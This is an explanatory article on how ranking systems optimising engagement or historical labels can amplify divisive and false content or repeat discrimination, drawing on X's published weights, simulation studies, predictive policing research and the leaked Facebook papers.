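# When ranking systems optimise a narrow metric: evidence on radicalisation, misinformation and discrimination

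## How a ranking system is given its target

A ranking system is software that scores every item or person in a pool and sorts them by score. Such systems order social media feeds, recommend videos, choose which users see which advertisements, and produce the risk scores that hospitals, courts and lenders consult. Operators usually want to rank by something that is hard to measure, such as a user's satisfaction over years or a patient's need for care. Engineers therefore have the software predict something easier to record, such as clicks, minutes of viewing, spending, or past decisions by staff. Since the late 2010s, researchers, journalists, regulators and courts have investigated whether this substitution led feeds to promote extremist and false material, and whether it led other ranking systems to repeat the discrimination in their historical data.

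Early social networks ranked very little. Users read posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Researchers call this a chronological feed and still use it as a baseline for comparison. Reposting then let a post travel beyond its author's followers. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and that the success of TikTok, where software picks nearly everything a user watches, pushed Instagram and Facebook in the same direction.

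### From a pool of posts to a feed

Twitter's ranking system is unusually well documented because the company, now called X, published much of the code in March 2023 and has released newer versions since. In a blog post accompanying the first release, Twitter said that each time a user opened the "For You" feed, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user followed. The system found the rest by looking at what the user's contacts had reacted to and which posts were popular among people with similar interests. Engagement (recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time) therefore shaped the pool before the main ranking began.

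A neural network then estimated, for each candidate post, the probability that the user would take each of ten actions, such as liking, reposting or replying. The system combined those estimates into one score per post and sorted the posts by score. Further rules adjusted the list for variety, and the software added advertisements before sending the result to the user's phone. The company said the whole process took under 1.5 seconds and ran about five billion times a day.

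After showing the posts, the system recorded what the user did with each one. The company continuously retrained the network on those interactions, so a reply could change the estimates used to rank later feeds.

### One score from several predictions

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, separate two jobs that the word "algorithm" tends to run together. Estimating how a user will react to a post is forecasting, and engineers can check a forecast against what the user did. Settling how much a reply should count relative to a like is a judgement, which the company makes by choosing a number. The 2023 system joined the two in a weighted sum:

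S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gave that action. In 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

In this invented example, two posts compete for the same user's attention. Post A is agreeable, and the model gives it a 0.10 probability of a like, 0.03 of a repost and 0.01 of a reply. Post B starts arguments, and its probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03. The sums are as follows.

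- Post A: (0.5 × 0.10) + (1.0 × 0.03) + (13.5 × 0.01) = 0.215
- Post B: (0.5 × 0.05) + (1.0 × 0.01) + (13.5 × 0.03) = 0.44

Post B ranks first, although the user is half as likely to like it and a third as likely to repost it. The reply term contributes 0.405 of its score of 0.44.

In August 2026 X published a fuller version of its code, which included the weights, according to a report excerpted on Slashdot. The reply weight had dropped to 5.0, while Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed the repost and like weights at their old values of 1 and 0.5. With these weights, Post A scores 0.13 and Post B scores 0.185. Post B still ranks first, but its score is now about 1.4 times Post A's, rather than double. For the same posts, user and predictions, Post A would rank first only if the reply weight fell below 2.25.

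The weights change, so anyone repeating this exercise should look them up again. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public code, Mick reports that by early December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708 and a predicted reply to a post by someone with whom the user shares a mutual follow had a weight of 20. Mick does not list the weights for an ordinary reply or a repost; if they are still 5 and 1, Post A now scores about 0.151 and Post B about 0.195. The 2023 figures also changed. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relayed an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 reposts. Soon after the release, Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter had already revised the file once, which may account for the gap.

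The real formula also contains more terms than the example. Some are negative, so a high predicted chance that the user will tap "not interested" lowers a post's score. The weights multiply predictions about one user, not the likes and replies that a post has already collected, so the same post can appear at the top of one person's feed and far down another's.

Because the terms are added together, more of one kind of engagement can always make up for less of another, at a rate fixed by the weights. Under the 2023 weights, a post that lost 0.01 in predicted replies needed 0.27 more in predicted likes to keep its place; under the August 2026 weights, it needed 0.10 more. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and argue that a post nobody will answer thoughtfully can still climb on quick reactions alone.

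### Proxies, labels and Goodhart's law

Ranking systems build their scores from engagement because it gives feedback on every post, as Narayanan explains in his first Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A company may also care about advertising revenue, whether users come back next year, and perhaps civic goals. These do not help it choose which post to show a person next, because nobody can trace the long-term effect of such a small decision. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the outcome its operator wants.

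A label is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. In a feed, each action has its own label, such as whether the user replied, and the proxy is the weighted total of the predictions. When a system makes only one prediction, the label and the proxy are the same.

YouTube's history shows how much the choice of target matters. Before 2012, the site ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and misleading or sexualised preview images became widespread. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, so a click followed by a quick exit counted for almost nothing. That fixed one problem, but watch time is also a proxy, and viewers may regret the time they spent watching. *Better Feeds* (2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report by researchers and industry specialists, concludes that platforms cannot learn what users value over the long term from engagement alone and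 need other data, such as surveys.

The general difficulty is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Economists had found what looked like a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. It broke down in the early 1970s, after officials had begun to rely on it for policy. Writing about British attempts to control the money supply, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing the auditing of British universities in 1997.

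A feed's ranking system picks out whatever scores well, including posts that score well for bad reasons, and the people who post adapt to it. Replies might be a fair sign of good conversation, but once the system ranks by them, some people will write posts just to attract them. X now labels posts that push readers to reply. Mick found a description in X's code under which predicted replies to such posts earn no points, though he could not confirm that X had switched on the final step.

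### The same structure in a hospital and a hiring office

This account also applies outside social media. A hospital that wants to offer extra help to its sickest patients may rank patients by predicted cost of care, and an employer with a thousand applications may rank applicants by how closely they resemble people its recruiters chose before.

| | Feed | Hospital risk score | Hiring ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
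| Pool | Recent posts | Enrolled patients | Applicants |
| Label | Likes, reposts, replies | Cost of care | Recruiters' past choices |
| Wanted outcome | Posts the user is glad to have seen | Help for the sickest | People who will do the job well |
| Benefit of a high rank | A place near the top of the screen | An offer of extra care | An interview |
| New record | The user's reaction | Next year's bills | The recruiter's decision |

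When a system makes only one prediction, that prediction is the score. The choice of label then carries the judgement that X expresses in its weights. This judgement is easier to miss, because no file lists it as a number that somebody picked. The stakes also differ, since a patient or an applicant who ranks low may miss out on treatment or a job, while a post that ranks low loses some readers.

### Three routes to failure

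A ranking system can do harm for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix: its metric can reward harmful content, its label can reflect past inequality, or its own outputs can contaminate the data engineers later use to train it.

Post B shows how the metric itself can be the problem. Suppose the user really is three times as likely to reply to B, as the model predicts, because B is infuriating. A more accurate model would only find infuriating posts more reliably. Facebook faced a similar question when deciding how much an angry-face reaction should count. The remedy is to change the weights or add signals other than engagement.

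Inequality in the label works differently, since the harm enters through the records. If two patients are equally ill but one lives far from a clinic and goes less often, that patient will have lower bills. A model that predicts bills perfectly will rank that patient as less needy, and if one ethnic group has worse access to care than another, the error will fall mostly on that group. Researchers call this label-choice bias, meaning unequal error between groups that arises because the label tracks the wanted outcome differently in each. Using a more sophisticated model does little to fix it. Narayanan observes in his second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which is about recommenders, that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. The same reasoning suggests that a hospital with this problem needs a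 different label, such as a direct measure of illness.

A ranking system's data become contaminated because the system helps produce the records it learns from. A feed collects no reactions to posts it never showed, and an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, so a mistaken low score can go uncorrected for a long time. A high score can also reinforce itself. Ziv Epstein, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote a study of X users' feeds, described such a loop in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). A user replies angrily to a post, the system counts the reply as engagement, and more posts of the same kind follow. The study was observational, so the loop is a proposed explanation for the pattern it found and was not tested by experiment. To break such a loop, an operator needs data that the ranking did not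 select, for instance from showing a few posts at random.

People often call all of these effects unintended, which leaves open whether anyone foresaw them. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by saying that the company had been "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". By his account, X then gave much more weight to predicted replies on friends' posts, which cut the amount of provocative material roughly tenfold. X presumably did not set out to make its users angry, but it knew about the problem and at least one way to reduce it, which matters when regulators or courts ask what a company should have done.

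### Recommended, seen, believed, done

People who argue about harm from feeds often don't distinguish between what a system recommends, what a user sees, what the user comes to believe, and what the user does. Evidence about one is only weak evidence about the next.

Even the effect of a post's score on the size of its audience is uncertain. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach, because reach depends on how users respond at each round, and only the company could measure that. Users may also never look at a post that is in their feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds.

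People can see a post without believing it. A person who replies to a false post may be correcting it, but the system logs the reply as engagement, just as it would log praise. The distinction between seeing and believing matters most for radicalisation, which means movement towards extremist beliefs or support for violence. A teenager who scrolls past an extremist video has seen extreme content but has not been radicalised by it. Most people who hold extreme views never attack anyone, and those who do have usually had many influences besides a feed.

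The hospital case follows a similar sequence. After the software flags a patient, a nurse may call, the patient may join the programme, and the programme may improve the patient's health. An audit of the scores alone can show that the software passed over sicker patients, but researchers would have to trace the patients to find out how much illness followed.

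## What models and simulations predict

Researchers can rarely rerun a social network or a police department with one rule changed, so some build a simplified model, on paper or in software, and change the rule there. They have to state the model's assumptions, which makes it easier to see which ones produce the harm and to ask whether they hold elsewhere.

### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries only to make its users happy, rather than to profit from their time. Even this platform can produce a feed that people regret using, because it has to infer what they want from what they do. The paper compares it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

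In the model, a user looks at posts one at a time, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it wants to continue with probability q. Each post also takes time the user could have spent on something else, worth W. The reflective self foresees how a visit will go and opens the app only if it expects to gain overall. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its interests as the user's real ones and assume that the supply of posts stays the same.

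A visit then has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, each worth v − W. In the second, the reflective self has finished but the impulsive self keeps scrolling, for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases gives:

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform keeps choosing posts with a stronger pull on the impulsive self.

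| p | Average session (posts) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A company that tracks only session length sees it double and then collapse, while the user's benefit shrinks throughout. Suppose the company had instead found posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q to 0.875 while p stayed at zero. The average session would again have grown from 5 posts to 8, but welfare would have risen to 8 instead of falling to 2, so the company could not tell from average session length whether users were better off.

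Posts with a stronger pull may also be better posts, so they are not always worse for the user. If v rises by 0.8 for each unit of p in the example above, welfare climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions average nearly 14 posts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a fair proxy for welfare when no content has much impulsive pull and all of it is about equally valuable. They suggest that platforms use surveys to find out whether this holds. If satisfaction rises with session length and then drops, the content is probably good but hard to stop watching.

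The model contains no estimate of p for any real feed. Li and Gao cite an audit which found that X amplified divisive posts users said they did not want, which is the kind of gap the model predicts.

### How keen partisans move a shared list

Kleinberg and colleagues consider each user alone, but on most platforms one person's reactions change what the next person sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the people with the strongest views also react the most.

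The study began with an experiment in May and June 2025, in which 432 people in the United States each looked at four lists of ten news articles, on gender policy, vaccination, immigration and climate change. The articles in a list all covered the same event, with two from each of five political positions, in random order. Participants chose one article and said whether they would like or share it. Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to choose it, so an article was roughly twice as likely to be chosen at the top of the list as at the bottom. People preferred articles from their own political side. About half of those with the most extreme views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

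The researchers then built these habits into a simulated news site that ranks articles by points. An article earns one point for each click and a bonus for a like or share. The site can also keep separate lists for left, centre and right, so that each camp's reactions count only towards its own list. At the highest bonus, 100 points, a click by someone on the far left is worth 51 points on average, compared with 36 for a click by someone who reacts 35% of the time. Articles chosen by the most committed readers therefore rise in the list that those readers share with moderates on their own side. Moderates tend to choose from near the top, so they click on these articles more and push them higher still. In the simulations, a bigger bonus and more separation both moved reading away from the centre and drove left and right further apart, with separate lists having the stronger effect.

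A second experiment, with 1,534 participants, tested this loop using lists that updated as people used them. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone, while others combined the 100-point bonus with full separation. When lists had the bonus and separation, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side, and these clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist news. Centrist participants' clicks did not change significantly. In the list shown to right-leaning participants, articles from the far right of the scale had an average position of 3.2, compared with 7.7 in the neutral list. Across topics and settings, the simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the results.

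This is good evidence that the loop can work on real people, but the conditions favoured it. The 100-to-1 bonus was large, and participants' own views clustered towards the ends of the scale. The experiment introduced the bonus and the separate lists together, so their effects can be separated only in the simulation. The "extreme" category is also broad, covering outlets that the website Ground News rates as "left" or "right" as well as "far left" or "far right", so some of the additional clicks may have gone to ordinary partisan newspapers. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read, not whether it changed their opinions, so the result concerns exposure rather than radicalisation.

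### Rebuilding X's 2023 ranking

Li and Gao simulated the response to a real ranking formula. They focus on engagement fungibility, which means that enough predicted likes can make up for missing replies. Drawing on a claim from psychology, they class likes and reposts as fast and impulsive because they take one click, and replies and quote posts as slow and reflective because they take some reading and writing. If posts from unreliable sources attract mostly fast reactions, they will do better under a formula that lets fast reactions replace slow ones than under one that requires some of each.

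Their data consisted of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labelled a post by the reputation of the websites it linked to, so only 2.2% of posts had labels. Among labelled posts with the same total engagement, replies averaged 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. These percentages exclude likes, the most common reaction. The difference looks smaller in the raw counts, where low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, and high-credibility posts averaged 2.1 and 3.2.

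To see what a different formula would do, Li and Gao trained a neural network of the published design to predict four kinds of reaction, using 18 facts about each post and its author where the company's version used several thousand. They then scored 5,000 posts under several formulas and simulated how far each would spread. They checked the simulated exposure against X's real view counts, in which posts from low-credibility sources had received about a third as many views, on average, as posts from high-credibility ones. The simulation gave a similar ratio. Li and Gao were therefore testing whether low-credibility sources would have received even less attention under another formula, and their results do not show that X favoured those sources outright.

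Changing the weights did little to shift exposure away from low-credibility sources. Of the 2,083 combinations that Li and Gao tried, about three-quarters shifted exposure towards those sources. Counting only replies and quotes achieved 6.9% of the improvement from their preferred fix, and the weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. In the averages they report, predicted replies already supplied more than four-fifths of a typical post's score in both groups under the 2023 weights, which may explain why ignoring likes and reposts gained so little. For the same reason, likes and reposts cannot have been boosting unreliable posts by much.

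The preferred fix is a threshold gate, which multiplies a post's whole score by a number between 0 and 1. That number drops below one half when the weighted total of predicted replies and quotes falls short of a threshold, so a post that few people are likely to answer gains little from its likes. With the threshold set at 1, the share of exposure going to low-credibility sources fell by 5%, and at 2 by about 8%. The highest-scoring tenth of posts stayed the same, so the gate mainly reordered the middle of the ranking.

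### Whether replies show reflection

The case for the gate depends on replies being a sign of thought. If they are not, the gate can widen an argumentative post's lead over an agreeable one. In the earlier worked example, Post A was the agreeable post and Post B the argumentative one. With a threshold of 1 and Li and Gao's standard setting for how sharply the gate closes, Post A's score drops from 0.215 to about 0.03 and Post B's from 0.44 to about 0.10, so Post B goes from scoring twice as much as Post A to three times as much.

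Twitter users say a post has been "ratioed", a public humiliation, when it attracts more replies than likes or reposts. *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024), a model of influence operations, therefore treats replies as moderately negative. In *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016), people who rated political exchanges found much more disagreement in replies than in quote posts, although the raters often disagreed with one another. If that difference still holds, Li and Gao's slow category combines two different kinds of response.

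More recent work points the same way. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (2025) found that critical posts tend to draw dismissive, critical and sarcastic replies. *F*** You Biden* (2026) found that replies on X that cross party lines are more toxic than replies within a party, in both directions. Cross-party replies are also common, with Democratic accounts writing 29% of about 709,000 replies to Republican posts. The problem may extend beyond X. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's popular feed, found that comments helped keep a post near the top, and that a higher proportion of undesired comments slightly raised its chances of staying there.

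Li and Gao have some evidence for their approach. Longer posts drew relatively more replies, angry or disgusted posts drew slightly more reposts, and the gate still worked when they sorted the reactions into fast and slow in other ways. To check individual claims, they had a language model rate 400 posts, but the gate demoted those rated misleading slightly less than the rest. They then looked at 851 posts to which X users had attached fact-checking notes, nearly all of which marked the post as misleading. These posts relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the gate would have demoted them slightly less too. A plausible explanation is that people reply to misleading posts to argue with them. Li and Gao accept that the gate does not detect misinformation and suggest adding a signal based on the text of the post.

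Replying takes more effort than liking, but that effort is weak evidence that users have thought carefully about a post. The gate may reduce the reach of unreliable websites, but it also risks promoting posts that start arguments.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where officers should patrol. This creates a tighter feedback loop than a feed does, because the patrols themselves produce some of the records, whereas people react to a post in their own way. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop using an urn, a standard device in probability theory.

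Ensign and colleagues model one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The other area's count stays the same because nobody patrolled there. The model assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate in each area, so the officer's own prejudice does not affect the counts.

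Let nA and nB be the numbers of balls, and let a and b be the chances that a patrol in each area finds a crime. The officer visits A with probability nA/(nA + nB), so the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is:

a·nA / (a·nA + b·nB)

An unbiased record would give a/(a + b). The formula differs because it multiplies each area's crime rate by how often the police already go there. If the two rates are equal, they cancel, and the chance is A's current share of the balls. The urn then does not tend to correct an uneven start, and the long-run split depends on the initial records and the early random draws. If a is larger than b, the chance is always higher than A's current share, so that share tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches 100%.

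Suppose each area starts with 50 records, and a patrol finds a crime 60% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. The department sends out 100 patrols before updating the urn. The average results are as follows.

| Round | Patrols to A | New records, A | New records, B | A's share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 53.3% |
| 2 | 53.3 | 32.0 | 18.7 | 55.8% |
| 3 | 55.8 | 33.5 | 17.7 | 57.8% |
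| 4 | 57.8 | 34.7 | 16.9 | 59.4% |
| 5 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 16.2 | 60.7% |

Area A has 60% of the crime, so 60% of the patrols would be the right share. In the urn model, A's share of patrols passes 60% in the fifth round and keeps rising.

The proof does not show how long this takes. In the example in the table, A's share would take more than 600 rounds to reach 90%. Ensign and colleagues point out that if one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, every patrol will eventually go to the second. But from an even start, the second area's records would have to grow about 31-billion-fold on average before its share reached 90%. Between areas with similar crime rates, the more realistic danger is that an early imbalance never goes away. Discarding old records speeds up the process, because recent patrols then account for more of the records that remain. When Ensign and colleagues removed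 1% of the balls per round and used figures from Oakland, California, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to one of two districts over 1,000 simulated days, although estimated drug use there justified sending 56.7%.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If the department gives these reports the same weight as crimes found on patrol, and residents report at the true rates, the urn in the table settles at about 65% instead of 100%, which is still five percentage points too high.

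Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discards records from each area in proportion to its share of patrols. If 60% of patrols go to A and the rest to B, the department keeps 40% of the records from A and 60% of those from B. Out of 100 patrols, that leaves 14.4 records for A and 9.6 for B, which matches the true ratio of 60 to 40. In simulations, the same filter kept a real policing algorithm's predictions close to the correct split, although they remained noisy. The correction works only if patrols find crime at the same rate as it occurs, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't.

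### From Oakland to Los Angeles

That algorithm came from PredPol, a large American vendor that had published its method. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, had already applied it to Oakland's drug-crime records. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population matched to the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. If police had followed the algorithm through 2011, Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

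The algorithm produced that result without feedback, by reproducing the pattern in the records. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that police would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places widened over the simulated year. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

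Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug offences were useful because health surveys provide an independent comparison, and that the feedback result does not depend on knowing where people take drugs. The Markup (2021) noted a further limitation, that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had issued to a police force.

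A field trial in Los Angeles seems at first to contradict these simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when officers received patrol maps made by an algorithm with arrests on days when a police analyst made the maps. The days were assigned at random. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. According to the American Mathematical Society, the predictive policing software PredPol grew out of research by Brantingham and his colleagues, so he was not a disinterested evaluator, but random assignment makes the comparison informative.

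The trial and the simulations tested different things. The Los Angeles software forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, and the urn model predicts only a weak feedback loop for such crimes. The trial also compared the software with human analysts, who may have had their own biases. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether arrests were biased under both methods, and that there may be more reason for pessimism about software that forecasts crimes police find at their own discretion.

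### When a mechanism is enough

A model can show that an outcome is possible. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform can make its users worse off even if it isn't greedy, and Ensign and colleagues show that police records can become lopsided even if no officer is prejudiced. In each case, the mechanism is enough to produce the result if the model's assumptions hold. Anyone who wants to defend a particular feed or police force therefore has to say which assumption fails there.

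Measurement is needed to show that the mechanism operated, and how strongly. In the urn model, either 65% or 100% of patrols go to the same area, depending on how much of the data comes from residents, and D'Ignazi and colleagues chose their 100-point bonus themselves. Even a close match between simulated and real results is limited evidence, because several mechanisms can produce the same totals. Li and Gao's simulator reproduced X's view counts fairly well, but the counts would look the same whether people had replied thoughtfully or in anger.

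## What companies' own documents and tests showed

Usually only the company that runs a feed can see its ranking formula, what every user saw, and what changed when engineers altered a weight. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook comes from leaks. The largest leak came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who secretly copied internal files before she left in May 2021. Her lawyers gave redacted versions to the US Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained them that autumn, shortly before Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta.

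The files contain real weights, and findings by people who could test them, which no simulation can supply. They are also a selection, because Haugen chose what to copy and reporters chose what to quote. Many findings therefore reached the public as a sentence or two, without a sample size or a method. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues at Gizmodo, puts the collection at more than 1,300 documents. Gizmodo had logged about 180 of them as published by June 2023. It withheld two of the five notes in a series on Facebook's main ranking metric because they contained sensitive information about the company.

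Some documents also record one person's opinion. In a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee wrote that people used Facebook less as soon as the company switched ranking off, but argued that ranking let bad content travel further. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

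### Points for meaningful interaction

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less. Staff feared that people might eventually leave, and never fully worked out why engagement had fallen, according to Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour exchanges between friends and family. He presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that they would spend less time on the site. Staff also discussed the change internally as a way to stop the fall in engagement.

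The new target was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how a team built the first version in just over a month. The team asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also drew on experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept users posting.

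| Interaction | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Ordinary comment | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The figure for ordinary comments comes from CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*. Metz lists replies to event invitations at 15 points, but Hagey and Horwitz list them at 5 or 30, depending on the type. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or word fragments, or included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

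A stranger's five-word insult could therefore earn a post 9 points, the same as 30 likes from strangers. Whether a comment counted as "significant" did not depend on whether it was friendly. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the company's research looked limited, because the note describing it did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

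MSI did some of what Facebook wanted, slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users. The two news reports conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz describe a decline, while Metz cites a 2019 research note that recorded an increase on the News Feed during 2018. In surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had dropped.

### Publishers and parties complain

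In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 15 points each, before any adjustment for relationships, the 16,000 comments would have counted for as much as 240,000 likes.

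That November, a Facebook researcher checked the pattern. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers and websites. This fits Peretti's complaint, although a provocative subject could attract both clicks and angry comments without one causing the other.

Political parties had similar complaints. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India told them much the same.

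These accounts show how people who posted for a living understood the incentive. They are weaker evidence of how much the posts changed, because the Polish figure was the party's own estimate, and parties and publishers had reason to blame Facebook for their own choices. Traffic data also give some reason to doubt that divisive outlets gained. In the first half of 2018, visits to Breitbart, a combative right-wing news site, fell by 46%, compared with 13% at BuzzFeed and 12% at ABC News.

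Outside researchers later found that engagement on the Facebook pages of local Republican parties jumped from autumn 2018, with no similar jump on Twitter. The timing matches reports of Facebook's algorithm change. But one of the researchers, Kevin Reuning, cautioned that nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

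### Fixes that had to protect the metric

Facebook's data scientists put much of the blame on reshares. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote in internal memos. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it.

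Early tests suggested that weakening this component reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made that change for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it. After meeting Zuckerberg, she told colleagues that he was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A fix that worked by reducing comments and reshares would probably not have met that condition, because MSI counted both.

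An earlier dispute at Facebook concerned keen partisans, the group D'Ignazi and colleagues later studied in their simulated news site. Someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had more influence on Facebook's ranking than someone who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were far more partisan than average. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that a team proposed reducing the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, worried about the effect on publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the proposal with its weighting cut by 80%.

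### The angry reaction

Emoji reactions let a user respond with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" instead of a like. One employee asked whether counting each one as five likes would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post report on the leaked files.

In November 2019, a Facebook researcher reported that "shares, angrys, and hahas are much more frequent on civic low-quality news". The same was true of political misinformation, toxic political posts and false health claims, including anti-vaccine material. CBS News, which published the passage, gave no figures for the difference. An angry reaction, like a reply, can signal an objection to the post itself.

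Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, according to a January 2020 memo reported by CBS News, and then to zero that autumn. It chose zero partly for public relations reasons. In a July 2020 proposal quoted by Metz, staff said they had consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

After the weight went to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is among the most useful findings in the leak because it comes from an actual change to the formula. It also suggests that this particular fix did the company little harm.

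But Nieman Lab did not report the size of the drop, or whether the data scientists compared randomly chosen groups of users. If they only compared results before and after the change, other changes could have contributed to the drop. Facebook also planned to ignore deleted and single-character comments and to revise the weights of other reactions from about 1 October 2020, and it made emergency changes around the US election in November. None of the reported changes stopped a long, angry comment from earning points.

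Critics of the news coverage pointed out that "love" had the same five-point weight as "angry". Reason (2021) reported that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, a ratio of about 26 to 1. The formula therefore rewarded strong feeling of any kind, and across the whole site "love" reactions added far more points than "angry" ones. These totals don't show how the formula affected political posts, where staff had found angry reactions concentrated on the worst material.

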